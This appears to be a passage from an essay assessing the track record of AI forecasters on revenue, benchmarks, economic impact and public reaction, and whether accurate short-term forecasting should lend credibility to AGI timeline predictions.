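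Revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected. Epoch AI notes that the AI Digest's survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure, which would have been growth at the high end of respondents' reasoning, gives only $19.2 billion. An exception is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecast was too high. He predicted annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the highest figure was $60 billion when *How did Leopold do* graded him that spring, and Anthropic was still at only about $65 billion in September.

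Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on output or employment by now. This isn't much of an achievement, because they have not yet had to forecast a year in which AI had an obvious effect on the economy. Revenue of $100 billion is about a tenth of one percent of world output, and AI companies could have earned twice what anyone predicted without visibly changing growth.

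Overall, forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on tests and its sales. They have been about right on economic growth and jobs, though little could have changed in either over the period. Those who expected AI to take over work sooner than it has were mostly company leaders. One likely reason their forecasts were too early is that replacing an employee takes more than the abilities that tests measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest capability scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

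Forecasters have also expected people and governments to react sooner than they did. Kokotajlo's forecast about propaganda, the AI Digest forecast about public concern and *AI 2027*'s forecast of a national effort in China all assumed that impressive technology would quickly change politics. Technology that requires construction has been slower than forecast too. The participants in the 2022 tournament who thought an Olympiad gold medal so unlikely greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 32 times the amount actually captured, and the experts' was 60 times. Their low AI forecasts seem to have come from treating software too much like other technology, since they weren't reluctant to predict change in general.

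### Whether a good record supports an AGI date

So far, people who forecast near-term AI progress accurately have not tended to agree about AGI, so their accuracy is not a reason to trust their AGI dates. In the AI Digest's survey, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast 2025 about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions that had come due and views on long-run risks to humanity. This result concerns risks rather than dates, but it is consistent with the survey's.

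Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil differ less about how fast AI test scores will rise than about what the scores mean. Lifland thinks they track progress towards automated research, while Erdil thinks most of the difficulty lies in things the tests don't measure. If both forecast the same score for next year, the result can't favour either view, however accurate the forecast is.

Results can help us choose between two groups' views when the groups made different forecasts. The tournament's experts gave the Olympiad gold medal 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the other three AI results 2 to 3.5 times. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But that calculation assumes the four results are independent, and nearly all of them reflect one surprise, so a fair ratio is probably closer to 4 to 1, which is still some evidence for the experts'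 view. The experts also gave AGI by 2050 more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, and these results are a reason to prefer the experts' figure. The two groups scored similarly across all 38 questions, but those included climate and weapons, so the overall scores don't show the difference on AI.

Over the whole tournament, individuals also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Still, a good short-term record may show only that someone was willing to extrapolate, which stops helping when the trend ends.

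Kokotajlo has the strongest personal record. When Collier asked him how far it should move her towards believing *AI 2027*, he said, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". For the 2021 essay, he had to time three changes: from predicting text to generating it, then to chains of thought, then to agents. *AI 2027* adds at least four more, including AI that learns continuously, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. If he has an 80% chance of timing each change about right, he had a 51% chance of getting the first three right and has a 41% chance of getting the next four right. The 80% is doubtful, because the later changes are less like anything that has happened before. His group's August model also missed the acceleration that METR's figures implied three months later, so even the most successful forecasters can misjudge the quantity their date depends on most.

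The record weakens the reasoning behind some late dates. Anyone who put AGI after 2050 because hard mathematics seemed decades away should now have an earlier date, since that reason no longer holds. The case for a late date is much less weakened if it rests on models doing badly at ordinary jobs, because Hong's results and the figures from inside OpenAI and Google still support that view.
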